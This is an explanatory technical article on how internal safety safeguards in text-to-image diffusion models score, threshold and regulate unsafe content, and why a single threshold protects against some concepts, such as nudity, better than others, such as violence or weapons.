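# Why safety thresholds in diffusion models work for one unsafe concept and fail for another

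## How a safeguard finds unsafe content inside a diffusion model

Text-to-image diffusion models, such as the widely used Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. They start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. They learn from very large collections of web images, which include nudity, gore and other material that most operators do not want a model to reproduce.

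An operator can refuse a suspicious prompt, run a classifier over the finished picture, or retrain the model to stop producing unwanted content. Some newer safeguards instead work inside the model while the picture is forming. They score each part of the unfinished picture for an unsafe concept, such as nudity, blood or a particular cartoon character, and change how generation continues wherever the score passes a threshold.

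Scores for different concepts are not on a common scale, so a threshold that catches nudity can miss weapons. Lowering the threshold enough to catch weapons can make the safeguard alter harmless images. Only a handful of papers have measured this problem directly, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

### From noise to picture

To train a diffusion model, developers take an ordinary image $x$, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture. At noise level $t$ the mixture is

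$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ runs from near 1 (almost all image) down towards 0 (almost all noise). A network that can do this at every noise level can also generate. The process begins with pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the current state, a sampling rule removes part of it, and the result becomes the input to the next step. The prompt influences every estimate.

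FLUX uses a variant of diffusion called rectified flow. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs its design from the public source code. The network in FLUX predicts the direction of a straight line between noise and image, whereas older models predict the noise itself. Both designs pass through a series of half-finished states, usually a few dozen, and a safeguard can read any of them.

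The half-finished states are grids of numbers called latents, not ordinary pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved denoising from pixels to latents to save computation. An encoder compresses an image into a latent, which is smaller than the image and keeps its visible content but drops fine detail. The model denoises the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. In FLUX, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. Each cell holds 16 numbers, according to the developer's paper, *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025).

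FLUX then groups the cells into 2 × 2 patches, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of the final image. A 512 × 512 image has 1,024 patches (*MotifFlow*, 2026), and a 1024 × 1024 image has 4,096. Inside the network, each patch has a feature vector, a list of 3,072 numbers that successive layers recompute. The individual numbers aren't meaningful to a reader, but patches with similar content tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, and a safeguard can use this similarity.

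The grid's resolution also limits what a safeguard can detect. The older Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that processes the latent at several resolutions. The coarsest attention grid that safeguards commonly read is 16 × 16, so one cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 512 × 512 image. A small knife or a badge on a sleeve may fill only one or two cells, so its score mixes with that of its surroundings.

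### How the prompt reaches the picture

Text enters the picture through attention, an operation in which each element of the network gathers information from other elements in proportion to how well they match. Every element produces lists of numbers by multiplying its feature vector with learned matrices. The query $q$ describes what the element is looking for, the key $k$ describes what it offers to others, and the value $v$ is the information it passes on. For element $i$ looking at element $j$, the weight is

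$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. This is the softmax function. It makes all weights positive and makes the weights for each $i$ sum to 1. The new content of element $i$ is the sum of all the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight.

Because the weights sum to 1, each word's weight also depends on the other words' scores. Suppose one image location matches three words with scaled products of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth word also scores 2, the first word's weight falls to 0.40, although its own match with the location has not changed. This complicates using an attention weight to measure how much nudity is at a location.

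In U-Net models, the text enters through cross-attention. The queries come from the image locations, and the keys and values come from the words of the prompt. Information flows only from text to image, and the word vectors stay the same throughout generation. The network already computes a weight for each word at every image location. Those weights, arranged on the image grid, form a cross-attention map that shows roughly where the model is drawing that word. A safeguard can supply its own words, such as "nude person", and read their map even when the user's prompt contains no such words.

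Newer models have largely dropped the U-Net. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, argued that a fixed text representation is not ideal and built Stable Diffusion 3 around joint attention, which puts the word vectors and patch vectors into one sequence where every element attends to every other. *Seg4Diff* (2025) separates four kinds of interaction in joint attention: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. Stable Diffusion 3 is a diffusion transformer, a stack of near-identical attention blocks. FLUX has 19 blocks with separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 blocks with shared weights. According to *TIDE* (2026), most current state-of-the-art image models use joint attention.

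Joint attention makes the old kind of map harder to read because the softmax now runs over words and patches together. In FLUX at 1024 × 1024 pixels, 512 text elements can compete with 4,096 patches, so the weight on one word depends heavily on how much the patches attend to each other. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the attention weights in FLUX over ten prompts and found that text dominates the first three sampling steps and attention among patches takes over soon afterwards. The same weight on the same word therefore means different things early and late in generation. The word vectors also change from block to block because they take in information from the picture.

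A safeguard can detect unsafe content without relying on words by storing feature vectors from known unsafe image regions as anchors and comparing each new patch with them. The Unified Visual Safety Regulator, which Yang and colleagues built for FLUX, works this way. It averages vector products without applying a softmax over competitors, so its scores can exceed 1, and a score of 0.5 does not mean a probability of 50 percent.

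### From score map to judged image

The safeguard follows the same steps whichever source the scores come from. It computes a score map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly each image location matches a concept at one denoising step. Locations that score at or above a localization threshold, τ, form the mask. The safeguard then regulates the masked locations by weakening attention to the unsafe source, adding noise, or guiding generation towards safe content. After denoising finishes, a judge, which may be a classifier, a vision-language model or a person, decides whether the image shows the concept. The harm rate is the share of generated images that the judge calls unsafe.

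Some safeguards also have a trigger threshold, a score above which the whole mechanism switches on, regardless of location. Harmless pictures that score below it pass through unchanged, but so do unsafe ones, even if the later parts of the safeguard would have worked well on them.

Mistakes in the score map are the hardest to correct in later stages of the safeguard. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the words "nude person". The raw map spread into the background and highlighted a cat, which the paper attributes to the rich meaning of "nude", since a cat is in a sense unclothed. The paper also reports that a map can cover most of the picture in the early steps, before any object has formed. When anchors are collected, the outline of a bare torso may include a strip of the sofa behind it. Sofa vectors then end up among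 the anchors, and sofas will score higher in every later picture.

The comparison with τ adds two possible errors, missing an unsafe location and flagging a safe one. Because each location is compared separately, the resulting mask tends to be speckled. Yang and colleagues found their first masks too fragmented to use directly, so they keep only the strongest connected regions, with an optional margin around them. This removes isolated false alarms, but it can presumably also discard a small region that was correctly flagged. The margin, when used, includes safe neighbouring locations by design.

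Even with a perfect mask, regulation can fail because it is too weak to remove the concept or so strong that it degrades the image. Li and colleagues describe a difficult group of cases in which the prompt triggers an unsafe image that the model has memorised from its training data. In these cases, the image settles in fewer than five steps, and later guidance has little effect on it.

Because the judge comes last, the harm rate includes its errors as well as those of every earlier stage. For example, Yang and colleagues' method located blood with 99 percent accuracy in text-to-image generation, but the judge classified 33.3 percent of the regulated images as bloody. Poor localization is unlikely to explain this. The regulation may have been too weak for blood, or the judge may have labeled images as bloody too readily, and the harm rate alone is not enough to determine which.

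### Why a threshold depends on two distributions

A threshold τ separates the scores of unsafe locations from the scores of safe ones. The hit rate is the share of unsafe locations that the threshold flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe locations that it flags. Raising τ lowers both rates. How fast each rate falls depends on where the scores for that group lie.

Suppose scores average 0.20 at safe locations, 0.65 at unsafe locations for concept A, and 0.40 at unsafe locations for concept B. Each group follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.08. The rates at three possible thresholds are then as follows.

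| τ | Hit rate, concept A | Hit rate, concept B | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | 89% | 11% |

A threshold of τ = 0.5 separates safe from unsafe scores well for concept A. It lies almost two standard deviations below the mean of the unsafe scores and nearly four above the mean of the safe ones. Testing only concept A would not reveal that the same threshold lies above most of concept B's unsafe scores, so the safeguard misses about nine in ten of that concept's unsafe locations.

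Lowering τ to 0.3 rescues concept B at a price. Eleven percent may sound tolerable, but a picture has many locations and most of them are safe. Take a picture of 4,096 patches in which 5 percent show concept B. At τ = 0.3 the mask would contain on average about 183 of the 205 unsafe patches, along with about 411 safe ones. More than two thirds of the regulated area would be harmless. In an entirely safe picture the mask would still hold over 400 patches, against an average of less than one at τ = 0.5. (Real errors tend to cluster on particular objects instead of spreading evenly, which changes how the damage looks but not the average count.)

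Choosing a separate threshold for each concept helps, but it can't fix overlapping scores. For concept A, any τ between 0.40 and 0.46 keeps both kinds of error below 1 percent. No τ does this for concept B, because its two means are only 2.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 5.6 for concept A. At the halfway point of 0.30, both errors are 11 percent, and moving τ in either direction reduces one but increases the other. So when a safeguard fails on a concept, the threshold may be in the wrong place, which can be fixed by moving it, or the scores may overlap too much for any threshold to work, which requires a score that separates the two groups better.

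The example simplifies by using a single safe distribution for both concepts. In a real system, the safe scores also change with the concept, because the safeguard scores the same harmless photograph against different references, such as nudity or weapons. Suppose concept C has the same unsafe scores as concept A, with a mean of 0.65, but safe locations score 0.40 on average against C's references. At τ = 0.5, the hit rate is again 97 percent, but the false-positive rate is now 11 percent. A test on unsafe images alone would show no difference between A and C.

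There is little published evidence on this. Yang and colleagues scored unrelated images from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, against two sets of anchors at the first denoising step. The maximum score was 0.2211 with anchors for Van Gogh's painting style and 0.1942 with anchors for the singer Taylor Swift. The gap is small, and two maxima give little information about the shape of the score distributions. The false-positive rates they report on benign MS-COCO material differ far more, at 18 percent for weapons and 1 percent for blood in text-to-image generation.

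False-positive rates also depend on which safe images are used for testing. Everyday photographs include few surgical scenes, marble nudes or film posters with fake blood, which a safeguard would probably be more likely to flag by mistake. A safeguard with a low false-positive rate on MS-COCO could therefore have a high one on a museum's image collection. The cat in Li and colleagues' maps is a similar case, which they addressed by including safe pictures of dogs and cats in their training examples.

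### The prompts, detectors and measures in these studies

The same few tools recur across the literature, and several of them affect what a reported number means.

I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts, is a set of real-world prompts that Schramowski and colleagues published with their Safe Latent Diffusion method. Its seven harm categories are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many of the prompts contain no explicit word, and many do not produce a harmful image on every attempt. Researchers often use only the sexual content prompts, though not always the same version of that subset. Li and colleagues count 931 prompts in it, and Yang and colleagues count 854.

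The usual judge for nudity is NudeNet, an object detector that looks for exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. The researcher chooses which body parts count and how high the confidence must be. This minimum confidence is a judge cut-off and applies to the finished image, whereas τ applies to the model's internal scores. Li and colleagues total the unsafe body-part classes that NudeNet detects, while Yang and colleagues count the images in which it detects at least one, so their totals are not comparable.

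CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns images and sentences into vectors in a shared space, and the CLIP score measures how closely an image's vector matches a sentence's vector. Most papers use the score to measure quality by comparing an image with the user's prompt, so a higher score means that the image follows the prompt better. Yang and colleagues also use it to detect unsafe concepts. They compare each finished image with the phrase "A photo of" followed by the concept's name, and count the concept as present when the score passes a cut-off. In their results, a high CLIP score is therefore good when it measures a match with the prompt and bad when it measures a match with an unsafe concept.

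FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. A separate network computes feature vectors for both sets, and FID measures how far apart the means and spreads of those vectors are. Lower is better. Li and colleagues report one FID against real photographs, which measures realism, and another against the unprotected model's output, which measures how much the safeguard has changed the images. Esser and colleagues computed FID from CLIP features, so their values can't be compared with those from the standard network.

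A harm rate needs to be reported with one of these quality measures, because a model that produces nothing recognisable would have a harm rate of zero. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a retraining method called SalUn reduced NudeNet's detections on the sexual prompts from 1,070 to zero, but raised the FID against real photographs from 58.0 to 80.3.

Before any of this measurement begins, safeguard developers use Grounded-SAM to mark unsafe regions in example images, then use those regions to train a score or collect anchors. Grounded-SAM combines a detector that finds the region matching a phrase with a segmentation model that traces the region's outline. Li and colleagues also gave it phrases to exclude, which kept hair and faces out of the marked bodies. Yang and colleagues warn that it may be less reliable for highly abstract concepts, whose meaning depends on more than how a region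 looks. This seems to include hateful imagery, since a gesture or symbol can be easy to outline, but whether it is hateful may depend on the rest of the scene.

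## Safe Latent Diffusion and SEGA: one setting applied to many kinds of harm

Researchers have used one setting for many harms since at least *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which steers an image away from a written list of unwanted content. *SEGA* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a general editing tool that can add or remove whatever a user names. Neither method needs extra training or a separate classifier. Both compute a score map from the model's own noise estimates, but they use different rules to turn it into a mask.

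### Steering with noise estimates

Both methods extend classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) described in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, developers drop the prompt from a random share of the examples, so one network learns to estimate noise with and without text. During generation the network makes both estimates at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

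$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the current latent, $p$ is the prompt, and the guidance scale $s_g$, typically between 0 and 20, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt.

Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third estimate, $\epsilon(z,S)$, from a text $S$ that lists the harms, and subtracts a safety term $\gamma$:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z) - \gamma\big), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big(\epsilon(z,S) - \epsilon(z)\big)$$

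The difference $\epsilon(z,S) - \epsilon(z)$ is the direction that would lead the model to draw the listed harms. The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent. Where $\mu$ is zero, only the prompt guides the image, so $\mu$ determines both where regulation applies (the mask) and how strong it is.

### A fixed cut-off on the difference between estimates

For each number in the latent, Safe Latent Diffusion computes $d = \epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z,S)$ and applies the rule

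$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min(1,\ s_S|d|) & \text{if } d < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The original paper prints a maximum here, but its text describes a cap, and Yu and Moon (2025) write the rule with a minimum in *SP-Guard*. The cut-off $\lambda$ works like a localization threshold, except that values *below* it enter the mask.

The paper's Medium configuration has $\lambda = 0.01$ and $s_S = 1000$. If the prompt estimate for some element is 0.400 and the safety estimate is 0.395, then $d$ is 0.005 and the element gets the full weight of 1. If the safety estimate is 0.300, $d$ is 0.1 and the element stays as it is. If the safety estimate is 0.700, $d$ is −0.3 and the element again gets full weight, although the two estimates are much further apart. So the rule tests which side of the safety estimate the prompt estimate is on, with $\lambda$ as a small margin, rather than how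 similar the two are.

The rule does not adjust for the concept. If one harm typically shifts the noise estimates more than another, the same $\lambda$ will select a different share of the picture for each. Schramowski and colleagues recommend values between 0 and 0.03 and offer four configurations, from Weak ($\lambda = 0$) to Max ($\lambda = 1$, which selects nearly everything). The stronger configurations also raise $s_S$ and start the guidance earlier. The paper matches the configurations to users, such as a professional artist or a small child, rather than to harms. All four use the same safety text, a list of 20 terms that includes hate, nudity, blood, theft and weapons. The *Diffusers documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used software library lists defaults that match the Medium configuration on scale, cut-off and warm-up.

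In Schramowski and colleagues' examples, one setting acts unevenly even within a single concept. The Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. It may remove nudity from plainly pornographic pictures but leave it in oil paintings.

### A top percentile of the safety estimate

SEGA drops the comparison with the prompt. It takes the concept's own direction, $\psi = \epsilon(z,e) - \epsilon(z)$ for a concept text $e$, reverses the sign if the aim is removal, and changes only the elements where $\psi$ is largest in absolute value:

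$$\mu = \begin{cases}s_e & \text{if } |\psi| \ge \eta_\lambda(|\psi|)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$\eta_\lambda$ is the $\lambda$-th percentile, so $\lambda = 0.95$ changes only the top 5 percent of elements. Brack and colleagues observed that the values of $\psi$ roughly follow a bell curve, and that the two tails encode the concept. They found that changing 1 to 5 percent of the elements was enough for the edits they wanted. When they added glasses to a face, the selected elements lay mostly where the glasses appeared.

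A percentile threshold corrects for differences in scale. If one concept's scores are all half of another's, a fixed cut-off can miss the concept with the lower scores, but a percentile threshold selects the same positions for both, because halving every score doesn't change their order.

It does not correct for how much of the picture a concept fills. Suppose a score map over a grid of 4,096 locations ranks every unsafe location above every safe one. A small concept, such as a knife, might cover 2 percent of the grid, or 82 locations, while a large one, such as a nude body in close-up, might cover 40 percent, or 1,638.

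| λ | Locations in the mask | Small concept covered | Harmless locations changed with it | Large concept covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 82 | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 205 | 100% | 123 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 410 | 100% | 328 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 1,638 | 100% | 1,556 | 100% |

Even with a perfect ranking, no row suits both concepts. If the concept is absent, the mask at $\lambda = 0.95$ still selects 205 locations, all harmless. A fixed cut-off would handle all three pictures, selecting 82, 1,638 and 0 locations, provided the scores kept the same scale. Detect-and-Guide later returned to a fixed cut-off after training its attention maps to suit one, and Example-Based Spatial Guidance uses a separate trigger threshold for each concept.

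The table probably overstates the trouble with large concepts. SEGA recomputes the mask at every step, so it can cover different parts of a body at different times, and a change in one place affects its surroundings in later steps. Brack and colleagues could restyle an entire picture at $\lambda \approx 0.9$. But area seems to have mattered in one case in their user study. SEGA added the requested facial attribute in 95 percent of cases overall, but made people bald in only 82 percent. Brack and colleagues attribute the lower rate to long hair, which often fills much of a portrait and needs stronger settings than the study used.

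SEGA lets the user choose a separate $\lambda$ and strength for each concept. The paper suggests a $\lambda$ of 0.95 or higher for most edits and 0.8 to 0.9 for changes to the whole image. An artist who can see the picture can follow that advice, but a safeguard's settings must be chosen before the picture exists. The area a concept covers also varies within a concept as well as between concepts, since a gun can fill the frame or hang on a distant wall.

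### Seven harms under the same configuration

Schramowski and colleagues tested Safe Latent Diffusion with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on all 4,703 I2P prompts, generating ten images for each. The table below shows the harm rates by category, and its last column gives the relative fall from the unprotected model to the Strong configuration.

| Category | Unprotected | Medium | Strong | Max | Fall at Strong |
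|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 63% |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 62% |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 60% |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 62% |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 75% |
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 74% |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 74% |

The harm rate falls by about 60 percent for hate, harassment, violence and shocking images, and by about 75 percent for the other three categories. Under the Strong setting, the rate for violence is nearly twice that for sexual content. The gap was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the rates were 0.19 for violence and 0.08 for sexual content.

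Much of the gap in results between violence and sexual content may come from the classifiers rather than the safeguard. An image counted as harmful if either of two classifiers flagged it. NudeNet detected only exposed genitalia. Q16, a general classifier, was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to praiseworthy. According to the paper, Q16 flags some unobjectionable images, and the false-positive rate roughly equals the harm rate under Max. If that holds for each category, subtracting the Max column from the Strong column leaves 0.03 for both violence and sexual content, 0.06 for hate and 0.07 for shocking images. The subtraction is crude, and it relies on the paper's assumption that most of the images still flagged under Max were harmless.

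SEGA's results on the same prompts show a similar split. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, rates for the same four categories fell by 62 to 67 percent and rates for the other three by 74 to 86 percent, with sexual content going from 0.29 to 0.04 and violence from 0.42 to 0.14. The reductions remained uneven across harms after the change from a fixed cut-off to a percentile, though Brack and colleagues chose settings to give results similar to Strong and used the same judge.

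The shared safety text also makes protection uneven across harms, separately from the cut-off. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the keywords for one harm at a time, then with all of them together.

| Keywords in the safety text | Harm rate, sexual prompts | Harm rate, violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (unprotected) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
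| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

The matching keywords worked well for both harms. Combining all the keywords weakened the protection, much more for sexual prompts. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to safety directions that partly cancel when the method merges them. Their remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance, finds the harm whose direction best matches the prompt's at each step and steers away from only that harm.

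These figures are hard to reconcile with the original results, in which sexual content was among the harms that the combined text reduced most. Without protection, the harm rate for sexual prompts was 35 percent in one paper and 67 percent in the other, which suggests that the prompts or the judges differ a good deal. In both papers, a single configuration protects against some harms better than others, but the results differ on which harm it protects against less well.

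### Nudity and violence at the same training setting

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested a retraining method called DUO on nudity and on violence at four settings of a parameter, β (*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) introduces DUO. The method generates an unsafe image, makes a safe version that otherwise looks much the same, and trains the model to prefer the safe one. The parameter β controls how far training may move the model from its original state, with a larger β keeping it closer. β is unrelated to a localization threshold, since it applies only during training and DUO computes no score map.

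Defence success below is the share of images in which the judge found no harm. Similarity measures how closely the images resemble the original model's, where 1 means identical.

| β | Defence success, violence | Similarity, violence | Defence success, nudity | Similarity, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 1000 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
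| 2000 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Nudity does better than violence in every row, but the two tests used different prompts and classifiers. The nudity test used 95 adversarial prompts from Ring-a-Bell, which an algorithm had searched for to get around safeguards, and NudeNet classified the images. The violence test used 150 ordinary I2P prompts, and Q16 classified the images. Shin and colleagues chose I2P prompts with a Q16 score of 95 percent or more, so they started with the material Q16 flags most readily, including anything it flags by mistake.

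Training also differed between violence and nudity. Park and colleagues found violence hard to remove as a single concept because it covers such varied content, so they trained separate add-on weights for blood, suffering, guns and horror, then merged the four. Shin and colleagues followed that protocol, so β = 250 refers to four training runs and a merge for violence, but to a single run for nudity.

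In the violence column, lowering β from 500 to 250 permits more change, and the images did differ much more from the originals, yet defence success fell from 0.75 to 0.61. Perhaps the images had become so distorted that Q16 flagged them for other reasons. The comparison with nudity is weak evidence that violence is intrinsically harder to remove, and it provides no evidence about thresholds inside the model.

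The effect of a given β also varies across models and methods. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate images in only a few steps. In its comparison, DUO left 98 NudeNet detections at β = 100 and 530 at β = 250, while another method, CePU, left 5 at β = 250.

In their main experiment, which bears more directly on Safe Latent Diffusion, Shin and colleagues added its Medium configuration to the retrained models, with a separate list of unwanted terms for each task. At β = 2000, this raised defence success from 0.19 to 0.58 for violence, but only from 0.44 to 0.48 for nudity. They explain that a retrained model no longer responds properly to the explicit words, so guidance based on those words has little effect. When they replaced the words with a text vector recovered from harmful images, defence success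 rose to 0.76 for violence and 0.94 for nudity. The same configuration can therefore succeed or fail depending on how well the model still represents the words in the safety text.

### SP-Guard: strength that follows the prompt

Yu and Moon built SP-Guard to address three faults they saw in Safe Latent Diffusion. The cap of 1 on $\mu$ limits the guidance available for very unsafe prompts. Stronger configurations spread the mask over unrelated parts of the picture. And the guidance weight grows with the gap between the prompt and safety estimates. *SafeGuide*, a later paper, similarly argues that fixed schedules correct harmless prompts too much and malicious ones too little.

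SP-Guard begins by estimating how unsafe a prompt is. For the prompt and for each unsafe concept $s_j$, it takes the direction $\Delta$ in which the text pushes the noise estimate. It then measures the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. It averages this over the first 10 of 50 steps and keeps the highest value:

$$P = \max_j\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t}\cos\big(\Delta_{p,t},\,\Delta_{s_j,t}\big)$$

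Guidance starts after those ten steps. Its strength is proportional to $P$, or zero if $P$ is negative. A multiplier starts at 4 and later drops to 1 to avoid visual artefacts. The delay could matter for the memorised images that Li and colleagues describe, because they settle in fewer than five steps.

SP-Guard selects the region by percentile, as SEGA does. It takes the top 10 percent of elements in the safety direction and gives extra weight to those whose local direction aligns with the prompt's direction. The area problem therefore remains, because in the earlier example a mask of that size covers at most a quarter of the large concept at any one step.

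Yu and Moon compared the methods on four prompt sets and averaged the results from four evaluators, including NudeNet and Q16. On Ring-a-Bell, SP-Guard had a harm rate of 25.5 percent, compared with 33.8 for Safe Latent Diffusion's Max configuration and 78.5 for the unprotected model. Max did better on the other three sets, with 10.0 percent against 11.2 on I2P. SP-Guard's advantage is mostly that it changes harmless content less. Max changed the images more, and on harmless MS-COCO prompts its FID was 33.9, compared with 20.8 for SP-Guard and 19.4 with no safeguard.

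It uses a default multiplier of 4, a 10 percent mask and a ten-step estimate for every harm, though the paper notes that the multiplier and the percentile still need tuning. The strength adapts to the prompt through a similarity score, but nobody has put that score on a common scale across concepts. If a typical nudity prompt scored 0.5 and an equally dangerous weapons prompt scored 0.2, the strengths before local weighting would be 2.0 and 0.8. Yu and Moon average their results over harms as well as judges, so the results can't show whether this happens.

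## Detect-and-Guide: training the attention map so that a fixed cut-off works

Safe Latent Diffusion and SEGA fit a cut-off to the model's existing scores. Detect-and-Guide (Li et al., CVPR 2025) instead trains the word vectors used to compute a cross-attention map until unsafe and safe locations score far apart, then uses the same cut-offs for every picture. The evidence that this works is fairly good for nudity but very thin for any other concept.

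### Fitting the words to the concept

Detect-and-Guide starts from the vectors for "nude person". Before training, their attention map also highlights parts of the background and a cat. Researchers call this attention leakage. One known cause is that the text encoder mixes information between words before the image model receives them, so each word's vector also carries some of its context.

Li and colleagues leave the image model unchanged and train only these vectors. They generate five unsafe and three safe images in several styles, including painting, sculpture and photography. Grounded-SAM marks the exposed skin in the unsafe images, and the safe images get an empty mask. Each update uses one unsafe and one safe image. It computes the map for the current vectors, compares it with the mask, and adjusts the vectors to reduce the difference. The published settings run 500 updates.

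The technique comes from Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, who wanted to outline ordinary objects in generated images. Their loss at each location is the binary cross-entropy

$$\ell = -\big[\,y\log \hat A + (1-y)\log(1-\hat A)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, and $\hat A$ is the map's score there. A marked location that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. Training therefore pushes scores towards the two ends of the scale and leaves a wide gap in which a cut-off can sit.

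Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also provide the best available test of whether one cut-off can then work for many concepts. They trained a vector for each of 20 object classes, using one annotated image per class, and applied the same cut-off to all of them. The table shows some of their results on images with complex captions. Overlap is the area shared by the computed mask and a hand-drawn one, divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

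| Class | Overlap, ordinary word | Overlap, trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 84.9% | 94.5% |
| Cat | 67.9% | 87.6% |
| Aeroplane | 65.1% | 67.8% |
| Car | 47.5% | 63.2% |
| Person | 19.7% | 60.9% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 58.2% | 69.2% |

Training improved overlap most for the classes where using the ordinary word had given the worst results. Among the ten classes that the paper lists individually, the gap in overlap between the best and the worst shrank from 65 points to 34. The remaining gap is still large, but some of it may come from ragged outlines, which no threshold would fix.

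Marcos-Manchón and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.4 of the map's peak value for ordinary words but at 0.8 for trained vectors, because training had raised the scores around the objects. A developer can thus keep the same threshold from one trained concept to the next, but may have to choose a new one after changing the training.

The choice of layers may also make small concepts harder to detect. Li and colleagues found the finest attention maps, at 64 × 64, too noisy for training and used only the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 maps. Similarly, using trained vectors on simple images, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues got an overlap of 78.9 percent from the 16 × 16 maps alone and 43.5 percent from the 64 × 64 maps alone. The coarse maps carry more meaning but blur small objects into their surroundings.

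### Two cut-offs on one map

Detect-and-Guide rescales each map so that its values run from 0 to 1. This is min-max scaling:

$$\hat A = \frac{A - \min A}{\max A - \min A}$$

The localization threshold τ is 0.01, so a location enters the mask if its scaled score is at least one hundredth of the way from the map's lowest value to its highest. This low threshold can work because training has pushed harmless locations close to zero, and because Li and colleagues picked the value after looking at the distribution of scores. On an untrained map, most locations would pass. In their main experiments, a location must also pass SEGA's percentile test, so the fixed cut-off narrows the older mask rather than fully replacing it.

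A second cut-off, at 0.5, helps to set the strength of the regulation. The method finds connected regions that score at least 0.5 and measures the area of each. At a location in such a region the strength is

$$S = 5\,a\,T$$

where $a$ is the share of the picture that the region fills and $T$ rises from 1 to 5 with the location's own score. Locations between 0.01 and 0.5 take their area factor from the highlighted regions by interpolation. (The supplement prints $T$ as the maximum of $\hat A/0.01$ and 5, which would give values up to 100. The stated range of 1 to 5 fits a minimum, and in that case every score from 0.05 upwards gets the full 5.)

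With $T$ at 5, a figure that fills 20 percent of the picture receives a strength of 5, and one that fills 1 percent receives 0.25. Li and colleagues chose this design after seeing that marble sculptures of different sizes needed different strengths. They then removed each part in turn and measured the change to harmless images and the erase rate, which is the relative fall in NudeNet's detections on the sexual I2P prompts.

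| Version | Erase rate | FID against the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| SEGA alone | 86% | 33.5 |
| Detect-and-Guide with SEGA | 92% | 23.7 |
| Without the area factor | 97% | 38.6 |
| Without the score factor $T$ | 54% | 15.9 |

The area factor lowers erasure by five points but considerably reduces changes to harmless pictures. That looks like a reasonable trade for nudity, but it could be a bad one for weapons or hateful badges, which are often small but no less harmful. Even with fixed cut-offs, the guidance strength would depend on the typical size of the concept.

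### Recognising a picture without the concept

Min-max scaling puts every map on the same range, but it discards how strong the match was. Suppose the raw scores run from 0.02 to 0.60 in a picture with a nude figure, and from 0.01 to 0.05 in a picture of an empty room. After scaling, both maps run from 0 to 1. A location halfway up the range scores 0.5 in each, although its raw value is 0.31 in the first picture and 0.03 in the second.

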